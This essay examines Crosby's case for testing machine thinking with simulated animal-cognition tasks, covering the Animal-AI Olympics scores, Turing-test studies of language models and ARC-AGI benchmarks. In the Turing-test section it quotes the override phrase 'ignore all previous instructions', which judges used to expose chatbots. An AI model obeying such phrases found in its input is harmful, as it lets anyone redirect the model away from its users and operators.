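# Matthew Crosby's case for testing machine thinking with animal cognition tasks

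## Crosby's argument: from Turing's question to tests made for animals

In 2020 the artificial intelligence researcher Matthew Crosby published an article in the journal *Minds and Machines* on whether machines can think. He argued that tests adapted from research on animal minds are a better stand-in for that question than the conversation test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, and a better guide for building a thinking machine. Crosby was then a postdoctoral researcher at Imperial College London and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. That April the podcast Many Minds (2020) interviewed him as the leader of the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition in which AI programs attempted secret animal-style tests in a simulated arena.

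Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with them to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Most people now call this imitation game the Turing test. In modern versions, the judge usually has to tell a machine from a person. Turing also wrote of a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes, but Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this was his forecast for about the year 2000, not part of the rules.

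Crosby borrows from comparative cognition, the study of how different species perceive, remember, learn and solve problems, mostly through controlled behavioural tests. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, crows drop nuts onto roads and come back for the cracked ones. They may have learned that cars crack nuts, or they may drop nuts from a height whether or not there are cars. To find out, a researcher compares what the birds do when a car is coming and when none is, and controls for the season, the time of day and the distance to the nearest nut tree. Researchers are wary of explanations that credit animals with more intelligence than they have shown. The standard warning is Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) retell the story for AI researchers in *Bringing Comparative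 Cognition To Computers*, explaining that the horse's owner was unknowingly giving him cues to the answers.

Many of the programs Crosby has in mind use reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program that perceives and acts) learns by trial and error to earn more reward. Turing had already described a simple version, a machine that becomes less likely to repeat whatever came just before a punishment signal and more likely to repeat whatever came before a reward. Laboratory animals work for food in a similar way, so tests made for them are fairly easy to adapt for these programs.

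### Replacing the question with a test

Operationalising a property means choosing something measurable as a marker for it. Crosby calls Turing's move a weak operationalisation, meaning that the test is a useful but fallible sign, since a machine might pass without thinking or think without passing. The test gives researchers the definite target of building a machine that passes, and at the end they will either have a thinking machine or be much better placed to return to the original question. *Turing's Brainchild*, a Santa Fe Institute Press introduction to Turing's article, compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop, because people can agree on whether the ball went in even if they doubt that Turing chose the right replacement for that question.

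Crosby takes this reading from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Can Machines Think?*, first published in 1985, Dennett (2004) stressed how hard Turing's task was and how unlikely any computer was to manage it. Firschein (1986), in *Turing Tests*, quotes Dennett insisting that Turing never meant the game as a tool for scientific psychology. Dennett called it "nothing more than a philosophical conversation-stopper", hard enough to satisfy the sternest sceptic. Crosby, however, wants a tool that gives engineers a target. Dennett had not recommended that use, although in his foreword to Epstein's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008) he acknowledged that the contests had taught people something about machines.

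How much should a fallible test count for? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats a pass as probabilistic evidence, stronger when the games are long and numerous and the judges skilled. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, makes this precise:

odds of thinking after a pass = odds before × P(pass, if it thinks) ÷ P(pass, if it does not think)

A pass is therefore worth something only if thinking things pass more often than unthinking ones do.

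That ratio can fall sharply once people start aiming at the test. Goodhart's law says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Crosby gives the example of judging a painting important if it has hung in a gallery with at least a certain number of visitors a year. This might work as an informal guide, but if it became the official standard, anyone with the right connections, or anyone willing to stick a picture on a gallery wall without permission, could have their painting count as important. He thinks the same thing has happened to the Turing test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, entrants in the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for conversation programs, designed their programs solely to beat the other entries, without thinking that their tricks would lead to a machine able to pass the real test.

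### Five requirements

Crosby gives five requirements that a stand-in for "can machines think?" ought to meet. His verdicts are roughly these.

| Requirement | Imitation game | Animal tests moved into a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant: passing takes abilities that belong to thinking, and few others | Depends on what the judge asks | Yes, if thinking grows out of acting in an environment |
| Expansive: the test covers many aspects of thinking | In principle; in practice only as broad as the judge's questions | One test is narrow, a large set is broad |
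| Solvable by exemplars: beings already accepted as thinkers can pass | Bar too high | Yes |
| Unpredictable: nobody can prepare the answers | Yes, if the judges are unpredictable | Yes, while the tasks stay secret |
| Actionable: the test gives researchers a workable plan | Mixed | Yes, with tasks from easy to very hard |

The imitation game has some relevance because its typed messages hide the machine's looks and voice. The rest of its relevance depends on the judge. Crosby wrote that a judge who only exchanges pleasantries ruins the test, and that it would then be fairly easy to build a machine that passes.

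Later experiments support his worry about judges. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 five-minute games in which each judge talked to a person and a machine at once. The judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model (a program trained on text to produce text), as the human 73% of the time when it was told to act as an introverted young person who uses slang. Without that persona, they picked it 36% of the time. Changing the acting instructions roughly doubled the same model's score, which strongly suggests that an irrelevant ability decided the result. The judges made small talk in 61% of all games and probed knowledge or reasoning in 12%. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre or typed commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", methods that don't obviously test thinking. Jones and Bergen describe the test as fundamentally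 a measure of whether a machine can stand in for a person unnoticed.

The length of the game may also matter. When Temtsin (2025) removed the time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, only one participant mistook the machine, GPT-4, for a human, though GPT-4 is an older model. In 2026, Wellyanto and colleagues wrote that language models perform strongly on the game, and *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reported a pass in Finnish.

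Crosby's case for the relevance of animal tests rests on theories of embodied cognition, which hold that thinking grows out of acting in an environment and predicting what will happen next. He states this assumption openly but does not defend it at length. Every known thinker acts and predicts in this way. A purely verbal test misses this shared ability because, as Turing wrote, the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". Readers who reserve the word "thinking" for higher, more abstract operations will want more, so Crosby offers them the harder tasks in his set, which include refusing a small reward now for a larger one later and choosing the right tool.

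A test of a vague property such as thinking needs to be broad, because testing a single component can mislead. Crosby compares this to testing whether a large number is prime by checking that it is odd, which is relevant but lets through far too many numbers. Turing's game is very broad in principle, and his sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem, but real judges cover much less. An animal experiment covers even less, and because working with animals is expensive, researchers often run one experiment in isolation on a small sample. Crosby thinks testing software instead solves this problem. A program needs no rest, costs little to test and can start afresh each time, so the same agent can face hundreds of tasks and many variations of each. The Animal-AI testbed has 900 tasks.

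The exemplar requirement favours an easy test. An exemplar is a being that people already accept as a thinker, and Crosby wants as many exemplars as possible to pass and as few other things as possible. He gives the board game Go as an example of a bar set too high. Only superb thinkers among humans can beat the best players, yet people do not generally regard the programs that now beat every human as thinking machines, because their skill is too specialised. Crosby, Beyret and Halina, in *The Animal AI Olympics*, make a related point about AlphaZero, a program that can learn many such games to a superhuman standard but cannot take up a game it has never seen without extensive retraining.

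Crosby says the imitation game also sets the bar too high, because its standard is average human performance and roughly half of all people fall below an average. But that average measures how well a man passes for a woman, a skill people don't need in order to seem human. His stronger objection is that the game excludes every creature without language. Most animals can solve at least some animal cognition tests, and humans can solve all the ones he uses. He doesn't claim that any other species could pass the whole set, since nobody has tested one on all of it. Because he wants a test that known thinkers can pass, he also rejects more abstract tests that other researchers have built from formal languages, which contain many problems that no known thinker can solve.

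A test with a low bar may pass things that do not think, and it relies heavily on unpredictable questions to keep them out. If engineers know the questions, they can store the answers. Storing answers is impractical for open conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the Turing test reports an estimate that a table of stored answers for a player who makes just 50 conversational exchanges would need about 10^22278 entries. But if judges tend to ask the same few things, the table could be small enough for a programmer to write.

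The problem hardly arises with animals, because a crow does not know it will be tested. Crosby's example is the Aesop's fable task, in which food floats out of reach in a container of water and the animal can raise it by dropping in stones. Corvids (the crow family) have solved it, but a bird that once knocked in a stone by accident could learn that stones bring food closer without ever considering the water. It would be stronger evidence of thinking if an animal facing the problem for the first time, with one beaker of water and one of sand, looked them over and dropped a stone into the water.

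Engineers prepare programs for their tests, and the usual way of testing makes it hard to see what the programs have learned. In machine learning, the test items normally come from the same source as the training items. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, an earlier paper by Crosby's group, Beyret and colleagues (2019) complained that most training tasks were identical or extremely similar to the test tasks. Suppose that every cow in a collection of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. The easiest rule for a program to learn is that green means cow and yellow means camel. If the test photographs come from the same collection, a program using this rule will label them all correctly, but it will label a camel on grass "cow". The photograph of a camel on grass is an out-of-distribution test, one whose items were not produced in the same way as the training material, and it reveals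 that the program was relying on the background color.

Such tests have to be fair. Camels can wander onto grass, so it is reasonable to test a program on a photograph of one there, but not to expect a program trained on photographs to read the written word "camel". Crosby admits that what counts as fair is partly a matter of judgement. His approach resembles an exam with a published syllabus and secret papers. Competitors in the Animal-AI Olympics had the arena and its objects in advance and knew what kinds of ability the tasks would require, but did not see the tasks themselves. Afterwards, he and his colleagues released all the tasks to help research. He concedes that this broke his own rule and that the public set is no longer a good stand-in for Turing's question. He planned a new hidden set for 2021. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023), including Crosby, continued to run agents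 on the 900 tasks in *The Animal-AI Environment*. The tasks remain useful for research, but by Crosby's standard a pass from a system that had trained on them would count for little.

Crosby suggests that the need for actionable research might be the most important of the five, because in 2020 he took the question to be about machines that did not exist yet. A test that no machine can begin to pass gives engineers nothing to work on. His tasks range from food placed directly in front of the agent to problems that he thought would take several breakthroughs, and a research group can work on one kind at a time. He calls the imitation game's record mixed, because in seventy years it had inspired progress in AI but had not produced a thinking machine. He also thinks its reliance on language started the field in the wrong direction, although Turing himself wanted researchers to try machines with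 good sense organs as well as machines that played chess. The recent passes do little to support the game as a research plan, because GPT-4.5 is a general-purpose language model that Jones and Bergen got to pass with a prompt.

Crosby applies the same requirements to a rival test, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. The solver sees a few grids before and after some change, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. Crosby likes the test's variety and its use of hidden problems. But he finds some puzzles tricky even for people, and he doubts that they isolate thinking. The winning program in the first competition solved about 20% of the unseen puzzles by searching through combinations of 142 transformations that its maker had compiled by hand.

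### What Crosby claims

Crosby writes that if a single agent passed every test, working from raw visual input in situations it had not met before, this "would necessitate the conclusion that the agent is a thinking machine". Elsewhere in the article he is more careful, and calls the testbed an acceptable marker but not an infallible test. The two statements are hard to reconcile, since a fallible sign cannot necessitate a conclusion. His argument supports the more careful statement, and it is fairer to judge him by that one.

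He claims much less about general intelligence. He says it is "unclear" whether the route to a machine with general intelligence runs through these tasks. Solving them would not directly help a program to play Go or handle long sequences of symbols. He adds that the abilities involved may turn out to be a necessary part of general intelligence. The announcement he wrote with Beyret and Halina before the competition was bolder, and described animal-level intelligence as a natural stepping stone towards human-level AI.

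Crosby uses this distinction to answer the objection that his account is too centred on biology, and that a machine should not have to look for food in a room with gravity to be credited with thought. He replies that this would be a fair complaint about a test of general intelligence, and that he was not proposing one. Researchers can define intelligence in the abstract, but thinking is harder to separate from the creatures that do it. He expects that people will only ever recognise it in systems that seem to interact purposefully with their surroundings. So it makes sense to test machines in surroundings with familiar physics, and to use the creatures known to think as a guide.

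Turing faced much the same objection, that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He thought the objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the imitation game anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry defends the Turing test against the charge of chauvinism on the same grounds: success is good evidence of a mind like ours, and nothing follows about creatures that cannot take part. Crosby's reply holds up for the same reason, provided that he draws conclusions only from passes. But Turing can use this defence too, because if a pass in the imitation game is meant only as a sufficient sign, it hardly matters that a crow could not play. Crosby's complaint that the bar is too high then has to rest on his other reasons for wanting a low one, which are that a high bar rewards specialised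 skill and gives researchers a poor place to start.

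## How the Animal-AI tests work and how agents have scored

Each Animal-AI test is a short episode in a small walled arena, which Beyret and colleagues described when they introduced the software in 2019. The floor is a square 40 units on a side, and the agent is a ball one unit across. The agent can roll forwards or backwards and turn left or right, six degrees at a time. It can also climb ramps and push loose objects by rolling into them, but it can't jump, grab or carry anything. At each step it receives its own speed and a grid of coloured pixels from a single forward-facing camera. The pixels aren't labelled, so the agent has to learn that a green patch is food and a grey one is a wall.

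Food comes in the form of balls. Touching a green ball earns a reward equal to the ball's diameter and ends the test. Yellow balls earn reward in the same way, but the test goes on as long as there is food left. Red balls cost reward and end the test. Some areas of floor also drain reward or end the test, in place of the electrified floors and traps in animal laboratories. To make the agent hurry, the environment charges it a little for every step, which adds up to one point over the whole time limit. Leaving out penalties, this gives:

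score = total diameter of food collected − (steps taken ÷ time limit)

One of the example arenas that Beyret and colleagues published has a limit of 250 steps. The agent starts near one end, with a wall somewhere ahead of it and a green ball of diameter 2 near the far end. An agent that gets round the wall and reaches the ball at step 100 scores 2 − 100/250, or 1.6, while one that never finds the ball scores −1. The tests in the testbed also have a pass mark, which the agent's final score must exceed. In *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*, Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020) say they generally chose the mark so that an agent passes if it collects as much food as possible in the time allowed.

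A file sets out the whole arena before a test starts, and after that only the physics and the agent's own moves have any effect. Animal researchers often step in during a trial, for instance to stop it once the animal has picked one of two options, so Crosby's group had to find substitutes. To force a choice, they start the agent on a platform that it can roll off but not climb back onto. In one experiment on memory in fish, the researchers created a delay by closing off the arms of a maze partway through. In the simulated version, a box starts falling from high above the arena when the test begins and lands in the middle of the maze about halfway through. The file can also schedule periods of darkness, when the agent's picture turns black.

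### The 900 tests

The testbed contains 300 tasks, each with three variations that may differ in the agent's starting position or the size of the food. Crosby and colleagues sort the 900 tests into 12 categories. The last two categories in the table draw more on AI research than on animal experiments.

| Category | Tests | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 162 | Reach food in simple arenas and get used to each kind of object |
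| Y-mazes | 69 | Choose between two arms that it can see at the same time |
| Detours | 45 | Go round a barrier, or in at the end of a cylinder, to reach food |
| Radial mazes | 54 | Search a maze without going back over the same arms |
| Spatial elimination | 27 | Infer where hidden food must be from where it is not |
| Delayed gratification | 30 | Leave a small reward alone until a larger one arrives |
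| Support and gravity | 27 | Predict where falling or supported food will end up |
| Object permanence | 90 | Act as though food still exists after it has gone out of sight |
| Numerosity | 90 | Choose the side with more food |
| Tool use | 126 | Use ramps and movable objects to get at food |
| Generalisation | 90 | Solve earlier tasks with new colours or unexpected features |
| Internal models | 90 | Solve earlier tasks while the lights go out |

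The competition grouped the same tests differently, into ten levels of 90 tests each, and later studies have kept that grouping. Scores under similar names can therefore cover different tests. For example, the tenth level, causal reasoning, has 90 tests, but the tool-use category has 126 because it also includes ramp and box-pushing tasks from lower levels.

### From animal experiment to simulated task

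The cylinder task tests whether an animal can resist heading straight for visible food. The researcher first places the cylinder with its opening facing the animal, so the animal can walk straight to the food. The researcher then turns the cylinder side-on, so the animal can see the food through the transparent wall but has to move away from it to reach an opening. Many species have managed this, although individuals of the same species vary. In the arena, a tunnel with food inside replaces the cylinder. There is no warm-up trial, but the competitors knew there would be tunnels and could train their agents on them.

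The best agent on this task, entered under the name ironbar, passed all but the two hardest of the nine variations. When it bumped into the edge of the tunnel, it immediately tried another route. Other agents kept bumping into the tunnel until the time ran out, as some animals do.

The delayed gratification test is modelled on an experiment in which great apes held off taking a bowl of food while more items were slowly added. In the simulated version, a green ball lies within easy reach while yellow balls roll slowly down a set of rails. Taking green food ends the test, so an agent that goes straight for the green ball gets its small reward and fails. To pass, it has to wait for the yellow food to drop, collect it, and take the green ball last. Crosby thinks this requires the agent to predict that the rolling food will come within reach. He grants that anyone who knew the task could find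 a way to pass without this ability. A rule like "never touch green while any yellow is in view" would probably be enough here.

The counting tasks come from a set of tests for primates, in which the animal sees plates of food and succeeds if it chooses the one with more. In the arena, the agent chooses by rolling off its platform to one side, and it can't go back for the rest. If all the food is in view, the agent doesn't need to count, because the side with more food also has more yellow in it. The harder versions hide some of the food. For example, one plate starts empty and the other has one piece on it. Three pieces then roll out of sight to join the empty plate, and one piece joins the other. The first plate now has more food (0 + 3 against 1 + 1), but an agent that goes by what it saw on the plates will choose the second. To choose correctly, the agent has to keep track of the hidden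 food and add it to the rest.

### The 2019 competition

More than 60 teams entered the Animal-AI Olympics, which ran for four months and offered over $30,000 in prizes. Teams could build any training arenas they liked, but the tests were secret. They could try their agents on 300 of the tests during the competition, but saw only a score for each category, according to *Animal olympics results*, a summary by GoodAI, one of the event's supporters.

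An experiment by Beyret and colleagues illustrates why the secrecy mattered. They used the same algorithm to train one agent on small square mazes, whose layout changed each time, and another in arenas with more and more randomly placed walls. On the small square mazes, the maze-trained agent succeeded 99% of the time and the other agent 64%. On circular mazes, which neither had met in training, the maze-trained agent succeeded 41% of the time and the other 39%, so the 99% score mostly reflected how closely the test resembled the training.

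Most entrants used deep reinforcement learning, which is reinforcement learning with a neural network. The winner, Denys Makoviichuk, competed as Trrrrr. One part of the winning agent's network processed the camera image and another gave the agent some memory of earlier moments. Makoviichuk trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that adjusts an agent's behaviour in small steps. After training it in hand-designed arenas with some randomised features, Makoviichuk studied its behaviour on a separate home-made test set, then introduced new arenas, rewards or settings in the next round to encourage more reliable behaviour. For example, a small bonus for moving upwards made the agent seek out ramps. According to Voudouris and colleagues, the winning agent trained for 70 million steps, while the second-placed agent, ironbar, trained for 20 million with a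 customised version of PPO.

The top agents passed about 40% of the tests. Crosby played them himself and passed 100%. He also wrote a purely reactive program by hand, which follows a few fixed rules for responding to green, yellow and red and does no learning. It passed 34%, so the best entrants scored only about six percentage points higher with training.

Crosby thinks the tests the top agents passed were roughly those that can be solved by associative learning, which links cues or actions with rewards without a model of why the link holds. Heading for green and yellow and avoiding red helps a lot. Between them, the top three agents also learned to get round transparent walls most of the time, escape from very simple mazes and use ramps, though not when to use them. Makoviichuk's bonus for moving upwards may help to explain the trouble with ramps, since the agent earned it whether or not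 there was food at the top.

Crosby and colleagues' results by category are below. Their baseline is another hand-written program, which steers towards food and away from red by adding up the colours in the left and right sides of its picture. The averages cover only the entries that passed more tests overall than the baseline.

| Category | Baseline (%) | Average entry (%) | Best entry (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
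| Y-mazes | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
| Introductory | 56.7 | 61.0 | 75.6 |
| Internal models | 28.9 | 40.5 | 57.8 |
| Generalisation | 26.7 | 35.0 | 54.4 |
| Radial mazes | 7.4 | 30.5 | 51.9 |
| Delayed gratification | 32.1 | 29.0 | 50.0 |
| Numerosity | 41.1 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
| Support and gravity | 40.7 | 30.6 | 44.4 |
| Detours | 0.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Spatial elimination | 0.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 |
| Object permanence | 0.0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
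| Tool use | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |

Crosby suggests 90% as a plausible cut-off for a robust solution, and no entry reached it in any category. The agents did worst when the food was hidden or they had to move something to get at it. One of the tool-use tests is based on the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler's experiments with a box and a banana. The agent has to notice that the food is out of reach, that a ramp would lead to it if there weren't a gap, and that a nearby box would fill the gap. Then it has to push the box into place before time runs out.

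Agents can get middling scores without the abilities the tests are meant to measure. A program that only adds up colours passed 29% of the internal-models tests, so some of them can't require much of a model. Many are easy tasks in which the lights go on and off, and an agent can carry on when they come back. The same program passed 41% of the numerosity tests without counting anything, while the best entry passed only 50%.

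On the support and gravity tests, the average entry did clearly worse than the baseline. Crosby and colleagues studied the agents' behaviour and found that many of them failed to recognise food in the top half of their view. They had presumably trained mostly with food on the ground, and had not learned that food brings a reward wherever it is. This is the same sort of mistake as labelling a camel "cow" because it is standing on grass. The baseline adds up colours at any height, so it did not have this problem. The average entry also scored slightly lower than the baseline on delayed gratification and numerosity.

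Some of these figures don't quite match the ones in Crosby's article. He gives the best detour score as 33% because he counted the cylinder tests separately. The best entry passed 12 of the 36 detour tests excluding the cylinder tests, which is 33%, and 14 of the 45 in the combined category, which is 31.1%. The reactive program he lists at 34% is probably not the baseline in the table, whose scores average about 28% when weighted by the number of tests in each category.

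### After the tasks became public

Crosby planned to replace the tests he had released with a hidden set in 2021, but that set doesn't seem to have appeared. *Animal-AI 3* (2021), the next major version of the software, came with the 900 old tests and some demonstration tests. Its version history lists new objects, signs and animal skins for the agent, but no hidden tests. Voudouris and colleagues describe a library that has since grown to include more than 12,000 tasks on object permanence alone, but it is open to everyone.

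Without a hidden set, nobody can give an agent Crosby's proposed test under his conditions. Researchers can still keep the public tests out of an agent's training, but readers have to trust their account of how they trained it. Before the release, Beyret and colleagues wrote that it would become even more important for researchers to disclose their training set-up.

Voudouris and colleagues instead trained agents on the testbed itself. As far as they knew, only one earlier study had done this, and it used a variation of the testbed. Their results appeared in *Behavior Research Methods* in 2025. Their main agent was Dreamer-v3, a 2023 algorithm that learns a model of its environment and had set a new standard in the game Minecraft. It practised on one variation of each of the 300 tasks. Training began with the 30 food-retrieval tasks, added another level every two million steps, and ended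 with an extra five million steps on the full set, for a total of 25 million. The researchers then tested it on all 900 variations, including the 300 it had practised on and 600 that were closely related to them.

Even so, Dreamer-v3 would have come only 25th out of 64 in the 2019 competition. A hand-written program would have come 27th, although it received the type and distance of objects directly instead of working from a picture. An agent choosing its moves at random would have come 60th, and a PPO agent with the same training as Dreamer-v3 would have come 61st. Dreamer-v3 beat the random agent on food retrieval, preferences, generalisation and internal modelling, but not on the other six levels. In a statistical model that allowed for the difficulty of each level, Dreamer-v3's odds of passing were about 6.5 times those of the random agent. The odds for Trrrrr and ironbar, whose makers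 had never seen the tests, were about 22 times those of the random agent.

The amount of training can't be the whole explanation, because ironbar trained for fewer steps than Dreamer-v3. The arenas competitors designed may have taught more than the test tasks did, and Voudouris and colleagues think that a better sequence of training tasks, or more training, could raise the scores. Dreamer-v3 can learn a single task in this environment. After a million steps of practice at collecting food that drops from a tree, it did about as well as a hand-written program meant to be nearly optimal. The comparison with 2019 is also rough, because the software's controls and graphics had changed in the meantime.

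No newer reinforcement-learning agent seems to have beaten the competition's leaders on the full testbed. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), which tested language models in the arena, still treated the 2019 top ten as deep reinforcement learning's best results on unseen tests. But few people appear to have tried to beat them, and the results of a 2023 algorithm trained for 25 million steps are weak evidence of what a determined team could achieve now.

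## Whether to start from physical action or from language

Crosby wanted researchers to build thinking machines from the bottom up, starting with one that can see, move and predict what will happen around it, and leaving language for later. He was arguing against the top-down approach, mainly symbolic AI, in which programmers write rules for higher abilities such as logic and planning without connecting them to perception or movement. In 2020 he judged that seventy years of top-down work had failed to produce a thinking machine, and that it was time to try the bottom-up approach.

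Crosby thinks that, at least in the creatures known to think, language more likely rests on an understanding of the physical world than the reverse. Animals perceived and acted for hundreds of millions of years before any of them had language, and babies reach for things before they can name them. He also cites a common argument that the capacity to think can develop only in something that can act on its surroundings and see what happens.

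Moravec's paradox also supports Crosby's case. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. The usual explanation is that these skills evolved over a far longer time than abstract reasoning, so they are more complex even though they feel effortless to people. By 2020 programs could beat anyone at Go or chess, but Crosby thought a robot that could solve the Aesop's fable task was still a long way off.

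Turing had a practical reason for leaving vision out. He supposed that higher types of thinking used only a very small fraction of the brain's storage, and that most of the rest probably held visual impressions. In 1950, a machine that could see therefore looked much harder to build than one that could converse. Crosby answers that technology had since advanced enough to make vision practical. By 2015, programs were learning to play Atari games at a human level from pixels.

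Other researchers have proposed more physical tests than Crosby's. In 1991 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued for a "Total Turing Test", in which a robot has to converse and also do everything people can do with objects and with each other. In 2023 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and a large group of colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", which would compare an artificial animal with the living one. An artificial beaver, for example, might have to build a dam. Like Crosby, they think human intelligence is built on abilities that other animals share and that AI still lacks. In Crosby's arena, the agent's body is only a ball that rolls and pushes. He chose it to keep the easier tests within reach of current programs, and he thinks that what an agent can do to its surroundings matters more than the body it has. But a ball can't do much to its surroundings, so his tests cover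 a small part of what Harnad and Zador propose.

### Thoughts that may need language

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez accepts that creatures without language can think in sophisticated ways about their physical environment, but he argues that they can't think about their own thoughts. To examine a thought, one has to hold it in a form one can inspect, and he thinks only sentences make this possible. If he is right, creatures without language can't ask whether they have good grounds for a belief, so tests made for them can't measure that ability.

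Danón (2026), in *Animal Thought*, describes Michael Dummett's view that animals without language have only "proto-thoughts", which are tied to what they are perceiving and doing at the time. If Dummett was right, an agent might pass every test in the arena with only proto-thoughts. Some of the tests give some reason to doubt this, since an agent that finds its way in the dark is acting on something it can no longer see. But the agent is still looking for food in its current surroundings, and none of the tests requires it to consider a fact that has no bearing on finding food.

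Crosby concedes that some human thinking is impossible without language, but he argues that a machine that thinks only about its physical environment would still show that machines can think. This is a good answer to his question, though readers who want to know whether machines can think as people do will learn little from it.

A more serious challenge is that human thought may differ in kind from animal thought. In 2008 the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that other animals can respond to relations they perceive, such as two things looking alike, but that only humans reason about abstract relations, including analogies and hidden causes. If so, a research programme could work through all the animal tests and still not have done the important part.

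Crosby answers that he borrows only the ideas behind the animal experiments, so his case doesn't require that the animals that passed them thought as humans do. His own standard is that a single agent passes the whole set of tests. He also quotes Penn and his colleagues, who wrote that "this cognitive gap must have evolved largely through incremental, Darwinian processes". He infers that an agent able to pass his tests might need only incremental additions to reach the full range of human thought. That inference is too hopeful, because many incremental changes can add up to a large difference. Bats evolved incrementally from fish, but that doesn't mean an engineer who had built a fish would be close to building a bat.

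Someone could also accept everything Crosby says about animals and still object that engineers don't have to do things in the order evolution did. People have written down an enormous amount about the physical world, and a program can learn from this record without a body. Moravec's paradox may even favour starting with language, because if abstract reasoning is easier for computers, it makes sense to do it first. Crosby limits his claim about the order to known thinkers, so it can't rule out a different order for machines.

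### The coloured-grid puzzles

Crosby compared his Animal-AI tests with Chollet's grid puzzles, which he called perhaps the best existing alternative. The puzzles need neither language nor a body. In one that he reproduces, the solver has to see some of the squares as a partly filled glass and count the empty levels. People find the rule because they naturally see objects in the grid. The 2020 winner instead used a hand-made list of transformations. Crosby took this as a sign that a program might solve the puzzles in a way that had little to do with thinking, and he doubted that an agent that solved Animal-AI would differ so much from a human.

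His own results don't really support that contrast. His simple reactive program passed about a third of the Animal-AI tests, a larger share than the winner of the grid-puzzle contest solved of its hidden puzzles. Shortcuts work on some tasks in both sets, and he can only argue that they would fail on his hardest ones.

Crosby also thought that even the best version of the 2020 winner's method was unlikely to solve the puzzles. Other methods have since done far better. The series is now called ARC-AGI and has its own annual contest, the ARC Prize. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score on the original puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year's competition. On a harder second series, the top competition score in 2025 was 24%, according to ARC Prize. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a system by Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% on the second series' private test in the results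 of 4 December 2026.

The third series, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and is closer to Crosby's kind of test, because the solver has to act. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, explain that at each step the agent receives a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of legal moves. It isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to work out both by trying things. Its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with first-time human players, and 100% means it finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. Chollet (2026) reported that humans could solve all the games and that the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March.

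By July, the best verified score on a private set of games was 7.78%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where it carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. The table adds the later scores that Faisal reports.

| Model | Standard setup (%) | With adapter (%) |
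|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

At its highest effort setting with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. It kept notes on objects, positions and rules in its own compact shorthand, along with plans several moves long. In 2020 Crosby wrote that nobody knew how to get a machine to build a picture of objects from its senses and reason with it robustly. Astra does the reasoning part very well. It also learns new rules during the test, which Crosby admitted none of his tests required.

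The games mostly don't test perception, because the agent receives the grid as an array of colours. ARC Prize also notes that the games are deterministic, with fixed mechanics and goals. The agent can't miss a moving object by misjudging its speed. So a system without a body can explore, predict and plan in an unfamiliar world, but these scores don't show that it could do the same in a world it has to see and move through.

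### What events have done to Crosby's bet

Language models have now passed the Turing test, which Crosby thought had set the field off in the wrong direction. The 2025 study by Jones and Bergen, in which judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, nearly 500 people took part, some of them students at the university and the rest recruited online. Judges picked LLaMa-3.1-405B, given the same persona, as the human 56% of the time, not significantly more or less often than the people it was up against. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

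The models also passed as human in 15-minute conversations, so the result doesn't depend on a five-minute limit. But Bergen explained that they were winning by making human-like mistakes rather than by showing what they knew, and said the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Crosby could accept all this, since it supports his worry about undemanding judges.

Mathematics is harder for him to set aside, because a system can't prove a theorem by seeming human. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team attributes the proof to the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 requires, which are finding goals, planning, memory and exploration.

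Crosby gave the failure of the top-down approach as a reason to try his own. Six years later, models that had learned mostly from text were contributing to some of the hardest work in mathematics, while reinforcement-learning agents in his arena had made little visible progress since 2019. His argument has been a poor forecast of which kind of research would produce results soonest.

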